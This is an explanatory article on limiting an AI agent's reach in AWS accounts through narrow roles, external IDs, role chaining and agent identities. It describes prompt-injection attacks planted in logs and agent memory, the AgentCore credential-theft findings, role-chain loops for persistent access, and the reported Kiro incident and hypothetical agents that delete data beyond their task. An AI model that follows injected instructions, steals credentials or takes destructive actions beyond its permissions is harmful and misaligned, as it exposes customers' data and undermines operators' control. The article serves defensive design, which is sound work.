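# Role chaining and external IDs: limiting what an AI agent can reach in cloud accounts

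## What a cloud role is and why an agent's access needs limits

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools. If those tools include calls to a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers, storage and databases, the agent can read a company's logs, restart its servers or delete its data. The agent needs credentials for this, and anyone who misleads it or steals them can use whatever access they grant. The usual way to lend permissions on AWS is through a role, and two features built on roles help limit that access. Role chaining uses one role's temporary credentials to obtain another's, so that a program reaches sensitive permissions through a series of narrow steps. An external ID is a value that a caller must present when it requests certain roles, and a vendor with many customers uses it to show which customer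 it is acting for.

Suppose a vendor runs an agent that diagnoses outages for 40 customers. The agent's program runs in the vendor's one AWS account. Each customer also has an AWS account, with two roles for the agent: a diagnosis role, which can only read logs, performance figures and configuration, and a repair role, which can make a few changes, such as restarting a server or rolling back a release. That makes 41 accounts and 80 customer roles. The vendor is invented, but the arrangement is common. AWS (2025) documents it with a fictional company that monitors many customers' accounts to help them cut costs.

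### Accounts, principals and roles

An AWS account holds resources and permissions, and many organisations have several accounts. A principal is an identity that can make requests. It can be a user, a role session or one of AWS's own services. A policy is a document of rules that AWS evaluates when it receives a request. A principal in one account can't reach resources in another unless a policy allows it.

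In AWS Identity and Access Management (IAM), the AWS service for identities and permissions, users and roles both have permissions. According to AWS's *IAM roles*, a user belongs to one person, while a role is meant for anyone who needs to take it on temporarily. A role has no password or permanent key. Taking on a role is called assuming it, and each period of use is a session with its own temporary credentials, name and expiry time.

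Every role has a permissions policy, which lists what the role can do and to which resources, and a trust policy, which lists who may assume the role and under what conditions. AWS's *How permissions and policies provide access management* explains that a role has both because it is an identity, which acts on things, and also a resource, which others act on by assuming it. In customer 17's account, the diagnosis role's permissions policy might allow only reading logs and server status, while its trust policy lets only the vendor's agent assume the role. The customer writes both policies, and the vendor cannot change either.

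### One AssumeRole call

Customer 17's web shop goes down. The agent's program, running under a role in the vendor's own account, sends a request to the AWS Security Token Service (STS), which issues temporary credentials:

```
aws sts assume-role \
  --role-arn arn:aws:iam::222222222222:role/AgentDiagnosis \
  --role-session-name outage-4821 \
  --external-id c17-8f2e0b7a \
  --duration-seconds 900
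```

The first line of detail is the role's Amazon Resource Name (ARN), its full address, in which the twelve digits are the customer's account number. The session name is a label that the customer will find in its logs. AWS's *AssumeRole*, the reference for this call, lists only those two fields as required. The call includes the external ID because customer 17's trust policy requires it. The duration is 900 seconds, or 15 minutes, the shortest AWS accepts; without that line, the session would last an hour.

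AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic* explains that AWS evaluates a request twice when the caller is in one account and the role is in another. In the vendor's account, the policy attached to the caller must allow it to call AssumeRole on this particular ARN. In the customer's account, the role's trust policy must list the caller, or the vendor's account as a whole, as a trusted principal, and the request must meet that policy's conditions. The call succeeds only if both evaluations allow it. Within a single account, a trust policy that lists the caller directly is enough, even if the caller has no matching policy of its own. Because cross-account access needs both approvals, either the vendor or customer 17 can block the agent's access to that customer's role without the other's help.

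If both sides allow the call, STS returns something like this:

```
"Credentials": {
  "AccessKeyId": "ASIA...",
  "SecretAccessKey": "...",
  "SessionToken": "...",
  "Expiration": "2026-12-05T14:15:00Z"
},
"AssumedRoleUser": {
  "Arn": "arn:aws:sts::222222222222:assumed-role/AgentDiagnosis/outage-4821"
}
```

The access key ID identifies which credentials the caller is using. The program signs each request with the secret access key and includes the session token, and AWS rejects these credentials after the expiry time. The agent now acts as a principal of the customer's account, and the diagnosis role's permissions policy limits what it can do there. The vendor's own permissions do not carry over to requests signed with the new credentials. AWS describes the caller as giving up those permissions while it uses the role, but the program still has the old credentials in memory and can sign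 the next request with them. Anyone who takes control of the program therefore has both sets.

A company that runs its own agent across its own accounts makes the same call and goes through the same two evaluations, but it has much less need for the external ID. The external ID protects against a confused deputy, which is a program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into using that authority on their behalf. When a vendor runs the agent, one customer could get the vendor to open another customer's account. AWS therefore recommends external IDs when a third party has access to other customers' accounts as well as one's own. A company with no outside customers still faces the other risks of running an agent.

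### Permanent keys and temporary ones

Instead of using roles, each customer could have created a user for the vendor and sent it that user's access key, a key ID and secret that work until somebody deactivates them. The vendor would then be storing 40 such secrets, and anyone who found a copy of one in a backup or code repository could still get into that customer's account years later. AWS tells customers not to give a vendor a user and its long-term credentials.

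Temporary credentials remove most of this problem. AWS generates them on request, so they don't have to be embedded in the application, and AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM* notes that nobody can reuse them after they expire. They can be recognised by their key IDs, which begin with ASIA, according to AWS's *Programmatic access with Amazon security credentials*. AWS still allows for permanent keys where software cannot use roles, as with some WordPress plugins, and for emergency access when the normal sign-in system is down. Neither exception applies to an agent that the vendor builds and hosts on AWS.

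### How an agent's access goes wrong

An agent's valid credentials can lead to harm if someone misleads the agent or steals the credentials, or if the agent makes a mistake on its own.

Attackers usually mislead an agent through prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. The diagnosis agent is badly exposed because it reads logs, which often record what strangers typed into a website. A visitor to customer 17's shop, with no AWS credentials, could enter a sentence in the search box that tells any AI reading it to look up the database passwords and send them to a certain address. An AWS blog post on agents' access to its services describes injected text directing an agent meant only to query database tables to write to or delete from tables outside its task. Injection can also reach beyond the agent that reads the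 text. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026) reports that security researchers at Zenity Labs used one prompt to compromise every agent in an account and region on AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents, because the platform's default role was too broad. AWS has since fixed the flaw and tightened the default permissions, according to Le Fil IA's *Un seul prompt a suffi à détourner tous les agents IA* (2026).

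A thief who steals an agent's credentials can use them from another machine, where no instruction given to the agent has any effect. Thieves search for cloud credentials systematically, and they now use AI agents to do it. *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (Markovic, 2026) describes an autonomous attacker that spent two weeks searching the AI search company Perplexity for credentials to Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. It failed there but stole secrets from two other companies.

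Attackers also use stolen credentials quickly. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes an experiment that left decoy AWS credentials on a small fleet of servers. Over six days, one operator took 53 of them and tried to use them on Bedrock within ten seconds of each theft. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) describes a decoy run by AWS, where an AI attacker also tested the credentials it found within ten seconds, then carried out 94 actions in under 13 minutes. The shortest session that AssumeRole can issue is 15 minutes, so an intruder working at that pace would finish before the credentials expired. Expiry is a good defence against an old key that turns up in a leaked file, but limiting the damage from a fast attacker depends on restricting what the session can do.

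Agents can also cause damage by mistake. AWS describes a hypothetical agent that is meant to delete temporary files but mistakes production data for them, and another that tries to cut storage costs, wrongly concludes that data in constant use is unused, and deletes it. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases of AI agents causing damage with no attacker involved, though Cyera sells protection against such damage.

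The cause of a December 2025 incident at AWS is disputed. Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make some changes, that the tool decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and that a system customers used was down for 13 hours. Amazon called this inaccurate. It said the interruption affected one cost-management service in one region and came from a misconfigured role, which could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected. Whether or not the AI was at fault, Amazon's account attributes the problem to the role's permissions, which someone designing an agent's access can control.

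### What the cloud's checks can and cannot stop

The vendor could write "never modify anything" into the agent's instructions. This would usually help, but injected text can override an instruction, and a model can't reliably enforce a rule on itself. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* therefore recommends putting the limits outside the agent, in ordinary software that applies them the same way every time.

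AWS's own permission checks are software of this kind. By default, they refuse every request except those from an account's root user, which has full access. A policy has to allow any other request explicitly, and an explicit "deny" in any applicable policy overrides an "allow" (AWS, 2025). The result depends on the caller's identity, the action, the resource and circumstances such as the time or the network, but not on the model's reasoning. If injected text leads the agent to try to delete customer 17's database while it is using the diagnosis role, the request still fails. An agent that can run shell commands can bypass any checks the vendor built into its tools by calling AWS directly, but AWS applies the same policies to that call.

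Limits on an agent's access work only if the agent cannot edit the policies that set them. AWS warns in *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* that agents with permission to create or change policies can raise their own privileges, unless a separate cap, which AWS calls a permissions boundary, limits them.

The checks don't take purpose into account. A repair role that lets an agent restart a server during an outage will normally also let it restart the server at the busiest hour of the year, because both are the same action on the same resource. Similarly, if customer 17's logs contain email addresses, an agent with permission to read the logs can read the addresses, and a misled agent may pass them on through another tool. Blocking harmful uses of a permission while allowing good ones requires a separate control, such as a person who approves each repair. After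 the December incident, for example, Amazon began requiring peer review for access to production systems.

AWS advises builders to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow, and to ask how much damage it would cause if it did. The established way to limit that damage is least privilege, which means giving an identity only the permissions its task requires, on only the resources the task involves. In practice, permissions tend to grow. A developer may grant every storage action because that is quicker than finding the right one, or add a permission whenever the agent reports an error, and nobody removes it later.

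Blast radius is everything an attacker can read, change or destroy after taking over one agent or one credential. It measures how well least privilege has worked. If the vendor had collected a permanent administrator key from each of its 40 customers and given them all to its agent, one successful injection would expose everything those customers keep on AWS. By contrast, someone who steals the session outage-4821 can read part of one account for at most 15 minutes.

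Stealing the credentials the agent used to request that session is far worse. If the agent's identity in the vendor's account can assume all 80 roles at any time, a thief with those credentials can use every role, including the repair roles, to reach all 40 accounts, however narrow each role is. The thief would also need the external IDs, but AWS does not treat those as secrets. A credential's blast radius therefore includes every role it can be used to assume.

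## Giving the agent an identity of its own

The vendor's agent needs credentials in the vendor's own account before it can request customer 17's diagnosis role, and these first credentials are the most worth stealing. The vendor could give the agent a permanent access key, an engineer's login, a role shared with other agents, or a role of its own. The choice affects reach (what a thief or a misled agent could do) and attribution (how well the logs show who did it).

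### Choosing the first credentials

A permanent key is the quickest option to set up. An engineer creates a user in the vendor's account, copies its access key into a configuration file and starts the agent. Any software can leak such a key, but agents also spread keys in the course of normal work. Allam (2026), in *How OIDC workload identity works*, points out that an agent able to run commands can read any file or environment variable (a setting that the operating system passes to a program) that the rest of the code can read. If the agent opens the configuration file while debugging, the key enters the text sent to the model's provider and ends up in the session's logs. Allam's company offers an alternative to such keys, but the problem is real, because every copy of the key still works. The cloud account's logs also show the same user whether the agent or a thief signed the request.

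An agent that runs under an engineer's login can do everything the engineer can. An engineer who maintains the vendor's product may be able to delete its databases or change its network, and the agent needs neither permission to diagnose an outage. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission*, part of the Agentic AI Lens design guidelines, lists this arrangement as a mistake because nobody can then tell the agent's actions from the person's in the logs.

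The disputed AWS disruption of December 2025, which Amazon blamed on an engineer's overly broad role, shows how much access an agent can inherit from its user. If the coding tool Kiro did make the change that caused the disruption, giving Kiro its own narrow role would have prevented the change, unless that role included the same permission. Separate identities would also have made the dispute easier to settle, because the logs would have shown which changes the tool made.

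Coding agents on an engineer's laptop are harder to separate from the engineer, because they often use whatever AWS login is already there. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) describes a way to mark their activity. Claude Code, Codex and Amp each set an environment variable with the ID of the current session or conversation when they start a tool. The company's identity provider, the service through which its staff sign in, can add this ID to the signed token it issues. A recent AWS feature, trusted identity propagation, then carries the ID into CloudTrail, the service that records calls to AWS. If an agent deletes a storage bucket, an administrator can trace the deletion to a single session.

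This relies on agents identifying themselves, which Steele considers a fair assumption because agents are generally not malicious. A misled agent might still run a command without the variable, and its activity could then look like the engineer's. The mark also does not change the engineer's permissions unless a policy checks for it.

Agents that share a role can each use permissions meant for the others. Suppose the vendor also has an agent that answers support emails and another that prepares invoices. A role for all three must include every permission that any of them needs, so a stranger who misleads the support agent with an email could use that agent to enter customers' accounts. The logs would show only the shared role, and an investigator would have to work out which agent had acted.

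The best choice is to give each agent its own execution role, which is the role its runtime environment runs under. The hosting platform assumes this role and supplies the program with temporary credentials, so the vendor has no key to store. The role can be limited to the permissions that agent needs, and its name appears in the log entries for the agent's calls. The drawback is that there are more roles to write and review.

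AWS recommends a role for each type of agent, so five copies of the diagnosis agent working on five outages would share a role. Separate roles for each type keep the support agent out of customers' accounts, but they don't separate the customers from one another, because the diagnosis agent uses the same role for all 40. That role's permission to request the customers' roles therefore needs its own limits.

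### Keeping agents and people apart

According to AWS, teams often confuse separating identities with separating permissions. Separating identities means giving the agent an identity that no person uses, while separating permissions means limiting that identity to what the agent's tasks require, with nothing inherited from a person. A company can easily do the first and neglect the second. An agent with its own role and a copy of the administrator's policy can still delete everything, even though its actions are easy to find in the logs.

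To make agents easy to find, AWS suggests role names of the form `agent-role-<agent-name>`, which here gives `agent-role-diagnosis`. It also recommends the tags `PrincipalType: Agent` and `AgentName: diagnosis`, which are labels that policies can check. CloudTrail shows such tags mainly for management calls made in sessions that carry them, so investigators should search by role name first and by tag second. Human operators should sign in through IAM Identity Center, AWS's central login for staff, and give up any separate users they have in individual accounts.

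The tags also make it possible to block agents from human roles across a whole company. AWS Organizations, the service for managing many accounts together, has service control policies (SCPs), which cap what identities in those accounts can do, whatever their own policies allow. AWS recommends an SCP that stops any principal with the agent tag from assuming a role with a tag for human operators. Its main statement could look like this:

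```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "sts:AssumeRole",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": {
      "aws:PrincipalTag/PrincipalType": "Agent",
      "aws:ResourceTag/PrincipalType": "HumanOperator"
    }
  }
}
```

The denial applies only when both conditions hold, so the agent can still assume other roles. The trust policies of the human roles should also refuse agents. The SCP is a second barrier in case a developer writes one of those trust policies too broadly.

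This barrier depends on the tags, so it does not stop an agent whose role somebody forgot to tag, or one that can remove the tag from its own role. Agents should therefore have no permission to change tags. The vendor's SCP also covers only accounts in the vendor's own organisation, so it has no effect once the agent is using the diagnosis role in customer 17's account. Customer 17 needs to tag both of its agent roles and set a similar rule to stop them from assuming its engineers' roles.

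People should not use the agent's role either. If an engineer can assume `agent-role-diagnosis` to investigate a fault, a log entry under that name no longer proves that the agent acted. The role's trust policy should therefore allow only the platform that runs the agent to assume it.

People who use the agent through the vendor's website have no AWS identity, so they need separate treatment. An employee of customer 17 who asks why the shop is slow signs in through the vendor's login system. On Amazon's AgentCore platform, the agent can exchange that person's login token for one that identifies both the agent and the user. AWS says that other services can check both identities and that the agent never takes over the user's credentials. AgentCore also stores tokens for outside services, such as a ticket system, by agent and by user, so an agent acting for one user can't retrieve another user's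 token.

None of this changes the execution role, which is the same for every user. When the agent calls AWS with that role's credentials, it has the same permissions whether the question came from customer 17 or customer 23, so the vendor's own software has to check that an employee of one customer isn't asking about another customer.

### How credentials reach the agent's code

Cloud platforms commonly deliver an execution role's credentials through a metadata endpoint, a network address that a program can reach only from inside the machine it runs on. AgentCore runs its agents in microVMs, small virtual machines that isolate them from one another. According to BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation*, the vendor chooses an execution role when it creates the agent, and AgentCore assumes that role and makes the temporary credentials available at the endpoint. The agent's program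 fetches them when it needs to call AWS. EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual servers, delivers credentials in much the same way.

The arrangement removes the need for a stored key, but any code inside the microVM can read the credentials. That includes the vendor's program, a script the model has just written, and a software library containing hidden malicious code. A general-purpose web tool may also be able to read them if injected text causes the agent to point it at the endpoint. Isolation between microVMs doesn't prevent this, because the code is already inside the microVM.

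BeyondTrust notes that AgentCore's Code Interpreter, a sandbox for running code, and its custom browser can run without an execution role, in which case the endpoint has no credentials to return. AgentCore's Runtime, which hosts agents, and its Harness, a ready-made agent built on Runtime, require a role.

The vendor could therefore run the agent's log-analysis scripts in a Code Interpreter with no role and pass in only the log lines that the scripts need. A malicious script could then misuse those lines but could not call AWS as the agent. The agent could still reach its own credentials, which is one reason to have separate software request the customers' roles.

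### The AgentCore findings of 2026

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined AgentCore's starter toolkit, a command-line program that sets up an agent and creates its execution role. The role's permissions covered resources across the whole AWS account. An agent with that role could read or corrupt every other agent's memory, the store of past conversations and facts that agents draw on. It could also download the packaged software of other agents and of unrelated programs, start any other agent, and run code in any Code Interpreter. Unit 42 named the problem Agent God Mode.

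These permissions reinforced each other. An agent needed the identifier of another agent's memory to read it, but Unit 42 found one of these identifiers inside a downloaded software package. Code Interpreters run under their own roles, so an agent that was not allowed to read a database could run code in an interpreter that was, without assuming another role. If the vendor had used this default, a stranger who took over its support agent could have started the diagnosis agent and tried to act through it. Separate roles would have made little difference, since each would have given its agent access to the other agents.

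Unit 42 reported the problem on 17 November 2025, and AWS sent its clarifications on 28 January 2026. AWS also added a warning to its documentation that the default roles are for development and testing. It told Unit 42 that the roles "should never be used in a production system".

Zenity Labs published AgentCorruption, its one-prompt attack on AgentCore, on 8 October 2026. The researchers built a simple agent, and the prompt made it send them its role's credentials. The credentials also worked outside AgentCore, so the researchers could use them from their own computer. Zenity Labs' *Security Research* describes the default role and the stolen credentials as a way into the entire region, meaning everything AgentCore ran for that account in one of AWS's geographic areas.

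According to *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026), the default role let the researchers find every agent in the region, download its source code, start agents that were never meant to be public, and read users' private conversations. They could also retrieve passwords and keys for connected services, and some of these credentials might give access to systems outside AWS.

They also planted instructions in other agents' long-term memory, so that each agent would fetch a web page before every answer and follow any instructions on it. The planted instructions stay in memory until somebody removes them, even though stolen credentials expire within hours. A company that only cancelled the credentials would leave the attacker in control of what its agents read.

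Zenity reported the access to the metadata endpoint on 25 December 2025 and the broad default role on 12 January 2026. AWS made changes in stages, and from 14 February all newly deployed agents used a stricter version of the metadata service, which requires the caller to obtain a token before asking for credentials. This makes it harder to steal credentials through a simple web tool, but it doesn't stop code that can run commands. In a test logged in May, BeyondTrust could still read a role's credentials from inside an agent's microVM.

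The default role stayed broad for longer. Cornelißen writes that Zenity found the role's permissions unchanged on 22 June, more than five months after reporting them. By 29 September, the role no longer let an agent start other agents, read private conversations or fetch secrets from AWS Secrets Manager, which stores passwords and keys. AWS had also narrowed other permissions. Zenity doesn't know exactly when AWS made the changes.

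AWS does not accept that this was a vulnerability. It closed Zenity's first report in April as "informative", and a spokesperson described the findings as "expected and documented behavior". That position is reasonable for the endpoint, whose purpose is to deliver credentials to code inside the machine. It is much less convincing for the default role. Teams that accepted the toolkit's automatic setup received a role that AWS considered unfit for production, and AWS's later changes suggest that agents could work with fewer permissions.

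BeyondTrust studied a way to obtain an agent's execution role without misleading the model. Anyone with the AWS permission `InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand` can run commands directly inside the agent's microVM, bypassing the model and any safeguards around it, and so obtain the role. A junior developer at the vendor who has no access to customers' accounts could gain that access this way. A broad AWS-managed policy for AgentCore includes the permission, so an administrator may grant it without noticing. BeyondTrust recommends an SCP that denies the permission to everyone except a short list of approved roles.

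Permission to create new agents carries a similar risk. A developer who can deploy an agent and choose its execution role could pick a role more powerful than their own and then read that role's credentials. Passing a role to a service this way requires the `iam:PassRole` permission. BeyondTrust advises companies to check who holds this permission for each role that AgentCore can assume.

AWS did treat two related software flaws as vulnerabilities. Mascellino (2026), in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*, reports that BeyondTrust found them in AgentCore's Python development kit, in a function that installs software packages for the Code Interpreter. An attacker who could influence the package name could run commands in the sandbox and, if the interpreter had an execution role, read the role's credentials. AWS fixed the first flaw in version 1.6.1. BeyondTrust then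 found a way around the fix, which AWS closed in version 1.18.1. Neither flaw broke the isolation between sandboxes, and the damage an attacker could do depended on the execution role's permissions.

A company's routine security scans can find the two flaws because each has a number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities and a fixed version to install. A broad role has no such number if AWS classifies it as documented behaviour. A new default doesn't normally rewrite existing roles in customers' accounts, so anyone who deployed an agent with a default role before the autumn of 2026 should read that role's policy and replace it if necessary.

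The vendor can also isolate agents by putting them in separate accounts. Unit 42 and Zenity both described access to other agents within a single account. If the vendor moved its public support agent to a separate account, that agent could not reach the diagnosis agent unless policies in both accounts allowed it.

### The agent identities AWS previewed in December 2026

On 1 December 2026, at its re:Invent conference, AWS announced another kind of identity for agents. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reports that every agent and every sub-agent it starts will have a verifiable identity with its own credentials.

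AgentCore already had a similarly named feature, the "workload identity." AWS's *understanding agent identities* explains that AgentCore automatically creates one for each agent deployed on its Runtime, and that companies can create them manually for agents hosted elsewhere. These older identities support the tokens that combine an agent's identity with its user's. They are separate from IAM roles, and an agent on AgentCore still uses its execution role to call AWS.

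The identities announced in December are part of IAM itself and use SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running software. According to Teleport's *Configuring Workload Identity and AWS OIDC Federation*, a SPIFFE ID is a unique, address-like name made up of `spiffe://`, the name of the system that issues it, and a path the company chooses. The diagnosis agent's ID might be `spiffe://vendor.example/agents/diagnosis`.

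An access key proves only that the caller has a copy of the secret. The new system also checks the program. According to 林 (2026), in *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證*, an administrator defines an identity template, and STS compares it with the actual characteristics of the environment where the program is running. If they match, the program receives either a JWT or an X.509 certificate as a short-lived credential. A JWT, a signed token, lasts for at most one hour. An X.509 certificate, the kind that websites use to prove their identity, lasts 12 hours by default, but administrators can set any period from one to 12 hours. The service that verifies the credentials can set its own limit, between 15 minutes and 12 hours.

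The AI attacker in AWS's decoy needed far less than twelve hours, so the vendor would do better to choose the shortest period its agent can work with.

The preview is free in AWS's commercial regions. 林 reports that it has built-in support for AgentCore's Runtime, for AgentCore's Gateway, which connects agents to tools, and for Amazon EKS, AWS's service for running software in containers with Kubernetes. A company can manage the identities centrally across its accounts, and the organisation's ID appears in the resource names, which makes auditing easier.

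Such identities should make it harder for one program to pose as another, and they give companies less reason to share a role among agents. They don't prevent prompt injection. A diagnosis agent misled by a log entry is still the real diagnosis agent in the right environment, so it will pass the comparison.

They also don't determine how much the agent can do. KBY Technologies quotes AWS's principle that an agent should have "no more access than the person it's working for". This is looser than least privilege. The engineer in the Kiro case had too much access, so an agent that stayed within that engineer's permissions could have done the same damage.

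It isn't yet clear whether the new identities will replace roles or be used to assume them. KBY Technologies, writing the day after the announcement, could not say how the identities would relate to existing roles and advised treating any design that depends on the new identities as provisional. 林 describes how a program obtains its credentials but doesn't settle the question either.

Existing ways of using SPIFFE on AWS still rely on roles. Microsoft's *Amazon Web Services Federation* describes a program presenting a SPIFFE certificate to AWS's IAM Roles Anywhere service, which gives it temporary credentials for a role. In SPIRL's *Tutorial*, the program instead uses a signed SPIFFE token to assume a role directly. In both cases, the SPIFFE identity establishes who the caller is, and the role's permissions policy determines what it can do.

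The vendor can therefore create `agent-role-diagnosis` now, with its own tags and narrow permissions. If the new identities work like the existing ones, the vendor will only have to change how the agent proves its identity, not the role's permissions.

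## Laying out the chain of roles

The vendor's `agent-role-diagnosis` can't yet read anything in customer 17's account. The agent could assume the customer's diagnosis role in one call, but a longer chain gives both companies more control over the connection. It adds a role for each customer in the vendor's account and an entry role in each customer's account.

### What each link needs

The agent starts under `agent-role-diagnosis`, its execution role. It uses that role's credentials to assume `customer-17`, a role in the vendor's account that can only enter customer 17's account. As `customer-17`, it then assumes `AgentEntry`, the only role in the customer's account that accepts callers from the vendor. `AgentEntry` can only assume `AgentDiagnosis` or `AgentRepair`, the customer's diagnosis and repair roles.

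Each link needs a permission on the caller's side and trust on the target's side:

| Link | Permission the caller needs | Trust the target needs |
|---|---|---|
| AWS platform to `agent-role-diagnosis` | The engineer who sets up the agent needs `iam:PassRole` | Only the platform that runs the agent |
| `agent-role-diagnosis` to `customer-17` | AssumeRole on `customer-17` | `agent-role-diagnosis` |
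| `customer-17` to `AgentEntry` | AssumeRole on `AgentEntry` in customer 17's account | The vendor's `customer-17` role, with the right external ID |
| `AgentEntry` to `AgentDiagnosis` | AssumeRole on `AgentDiagnosis` | `AgentEntry` |
| `AgentEntry` to `AgentRepair` | AssumeRole on `AgentRepair` | `AgentEntry` |

CloudSLAW's *Secure a Role Chain on Both Sides*, a lab from a free cloud security course, builds a shorter chain for a program that changes storage settings across one company's accounts. The calling role can assume only one named role, and that role's trust policy lists only the calling role. The vendor and customer 17 can restrict their link in the same way. The vendor attaches this statement to `customer-17`:

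```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "sts:AssumeRole",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::222222222222:role/AgentEntry"
}
```

The customer puts this one in the trust policy of `AgentEntry`:

```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": {
    "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111111111111:role/customer-17"
  },
  "Action": "sts:AssumeRole",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": { "sts:ExternalId": "c17-8f2e0b7a" }
  }
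}
```

In CloudSLAW's version, the calling role's policy has an asterisk in place of the account number, so the program can enter any account that contains the target role. A condition limits the program to one branch of the company's AWS organisation. The vendor's customers don't share an organisation, so the vendor should write out each account number.

Within a single account, a trust policy that lists the caller is enough to let it assume a role, so removing the caller's AssumeRole permission doesn't always break the link. If the vendor deleted that permission from `agent-role-diagnosis`, the agent could still assume `customer-17`. To stop it, the vendor would have to edit the trust policy or add an explicit deny.

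### A new session has only the target role's permissions

A session has the permissions of the role it belongs to. Earlier roles in the chain don't add to them. As CloudSLAW puts it, "you never inherit permissions from anywhere else on the chain". Earlier roles don't limit them either, so a role can have permissions that the one before it lacked.

Suppose `agent-role-diagnosis` can also read the vendor's troubleshooting guides. With `AgentDiagnosis` credentials, the agent can read customer 17's logs, but a request for the guides fails unless the agent signs it with its `agent-role-diagnosis` credentials. If AWS kept only the permissions that two roles shared, the chain wouldn't work, because `AgentEntry` can't read logs and so `AgentDiagnosis` couldn't either. People may expect this overlap because session policies do limit a session to what both the policy and the role allow.

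Narrow roles early in the chain therefore give no protection against a broad role at the end. Elastic's *AWS STS Role Chaining*, a rule for detecting suspicious chains in logs, warns that chaining can increase an attacker's privileges if the next role has more permissions. If customer 17 attached an administrator's policy to `AgentRepair`, the agent would gain administrator permissions even though the two earlier roles could do almost nothing.

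The chain also fails to limit access if the agent can skip a role in it. If customer 17 once let the vendor's whole account assume `AgentRepair` for a test and never removed that trust, any role in the vendor's account with permission to assume `AgentRepair` could do so without going through `AgentEntry`. `AgentEntry` can have the same weakness, because AWS tells customers to list a vendor's account ID as the trusted principal. If customer 17 does that, the vendor has to make sure that only the `customer-17` role has permission to assume `AgentEntry`. Listing the role instead, as in the policy above, lets the customer decide which role gets in.

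### The one-hour limit

AWS limits every session obtained through role chaining to one hour, even if an administrator has set the role's maximum session length to 12 hours, the highest value allowed.

AWS rejects a request for a longer session instead of shortening it. If the agent asks for three hours (10,800 seconds), the call fails with a message that the duration "exceeds the 1 hour session limit for roles assumed by role chaining". AWS re:Post's *Can I increase the duration of the IAM role chaining session?*, an article on AWS's help site, confirms that the limit can't be raised. A call that doesn't specify a duration gets the default of one hour and works, so a program can run for months without trouble and then fail when somebody increases the duration.

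The limit applies from the agent's first AssumeRole call. The hosting platform assumed the agent's execution role before any of the agent's code ran, so using that role to assume another is chaining. Removing `customer-17` and `AgentEntry` from the chain wouldn't give the agent longer sessions, because a direct call from `agent-role-diagnosis` to `AgentDiagnosis` has the same limit.

AWS's *Methods to assume a role* makes an exception for applications that use the role of the EC2 server they run on. The exception seems to cover the server role's own credentials, which EC2 renews automatically, but not any further roles the application assumes with them. A team planning to rely on the exception should first test it by requesting a two-hour session.

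The hour is counted separately for each session. If the agent assumes `customer-17` at 14:00 and `AgentEntry` at 14:40, both for an hour, the `AgentEntry` credentials last until 15:40. CloudSLAW warns that the chain breaks when any session in it expires. In practice, the program can no longer use the expired session to obtain the next role, but later credentials it already holds keep working until they expire.

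#### Renewing credentials during a three-hour job

Suppose the agent needs three hours, from 14:00 to 17:00, to analyse customer 17's logs. Its program can't extend a session, so it has to go through the chain again before the current credentials expire:

```
def new_diagnosis_session():
    customer = assume("customer-17", using=execution_role)
    entry = assume("AgentEntry", using=customer,
                   external_id="c17-8f2e0b7a")
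    return assume("AgentDiagnosis", using=entry, seconds=3600)
```

The program runs this function at 14:00 and again ten minutes before each expiry, at 14:50, 15:40 and 16:30. The final session would last until 17:30, so the job finishes in time. In total, the job uses four diagnosis sessions and makes 12 AssumeRole calls. Every renewal starts with the execution role, because AWS services such as EC2 and Lambda keep that role's credentials up to date automatically.

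AWS's *Assume role credential provider* describes a settings file that lets AWS's software libraries assume the roles in order. Each profile in the file names a role and the profile whose credentials it uses. Python code that calls AssumeRole directly has to handle session expiry itself, but the PyPI package *aws-assume-role-lib* renews chained sessions for it.

The job should also save its progress, or a failed renewal at 16:30 could waste two and a half hours of work. Renewals also improve security because AWS rechecks every permission and trust policy. If customer 17 removes its trust in the vendor at 15:10, the current credentials still work until 15:50, but the renewal at 15:40 fails.

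#### Loops

Someone who steals temporary credentials can get around the time limit if the roles can assume each other in a loop. SpecterOps' *Persistent AWS access with role chain juggling* (2020) showed that AWS starts a new session each time, so one set of stolen credentials can give access indefinitely. The thief can keep renewing sessions even after the vendor shuts the agent down. The three-hour job also keeps obtaining new sessions, but each renewal depends on the execution role, whose credentials stop arriving when the agent is shut down.

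SpecterOps found the technique while testing a client's security, and notes that trust between roles tends to accumulate as a company's AWS accounts grow more complex. A loop can involve three or more roles, which makes it harder to notice. It can also be a single role that trusts itself, which AWS describes for programs that need to add a session policy or session tags to a role they are already using. In the example, no role should be able to assume an earlier one, so `AgentDiagnosis` and `AgentRepair` should have no AssumeRole permission, and no earlier role's trust policy should list them.

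AWS re:Post's *Cross-Account IAM Role Chaining in the AWS SDK for SAP ABAP* says that the SDK allows at most five profiles in a chain and prevents loops by not letting a profile appear twice. These limits catch mistakes in a settings file, but someone with stolen credentials can avoid them by using other software.

### Who should request the credentials

So far the agent has requested its own credentials, so `agent-role-diagnosis` must be able to assume all 40 customer roles. Each role opens only one customer's account, but that gives little protection if one program can assume them all. Instructions hidden in customer 17's logs could lead the agent to look at customer 23's account, and every AWS check would pass.

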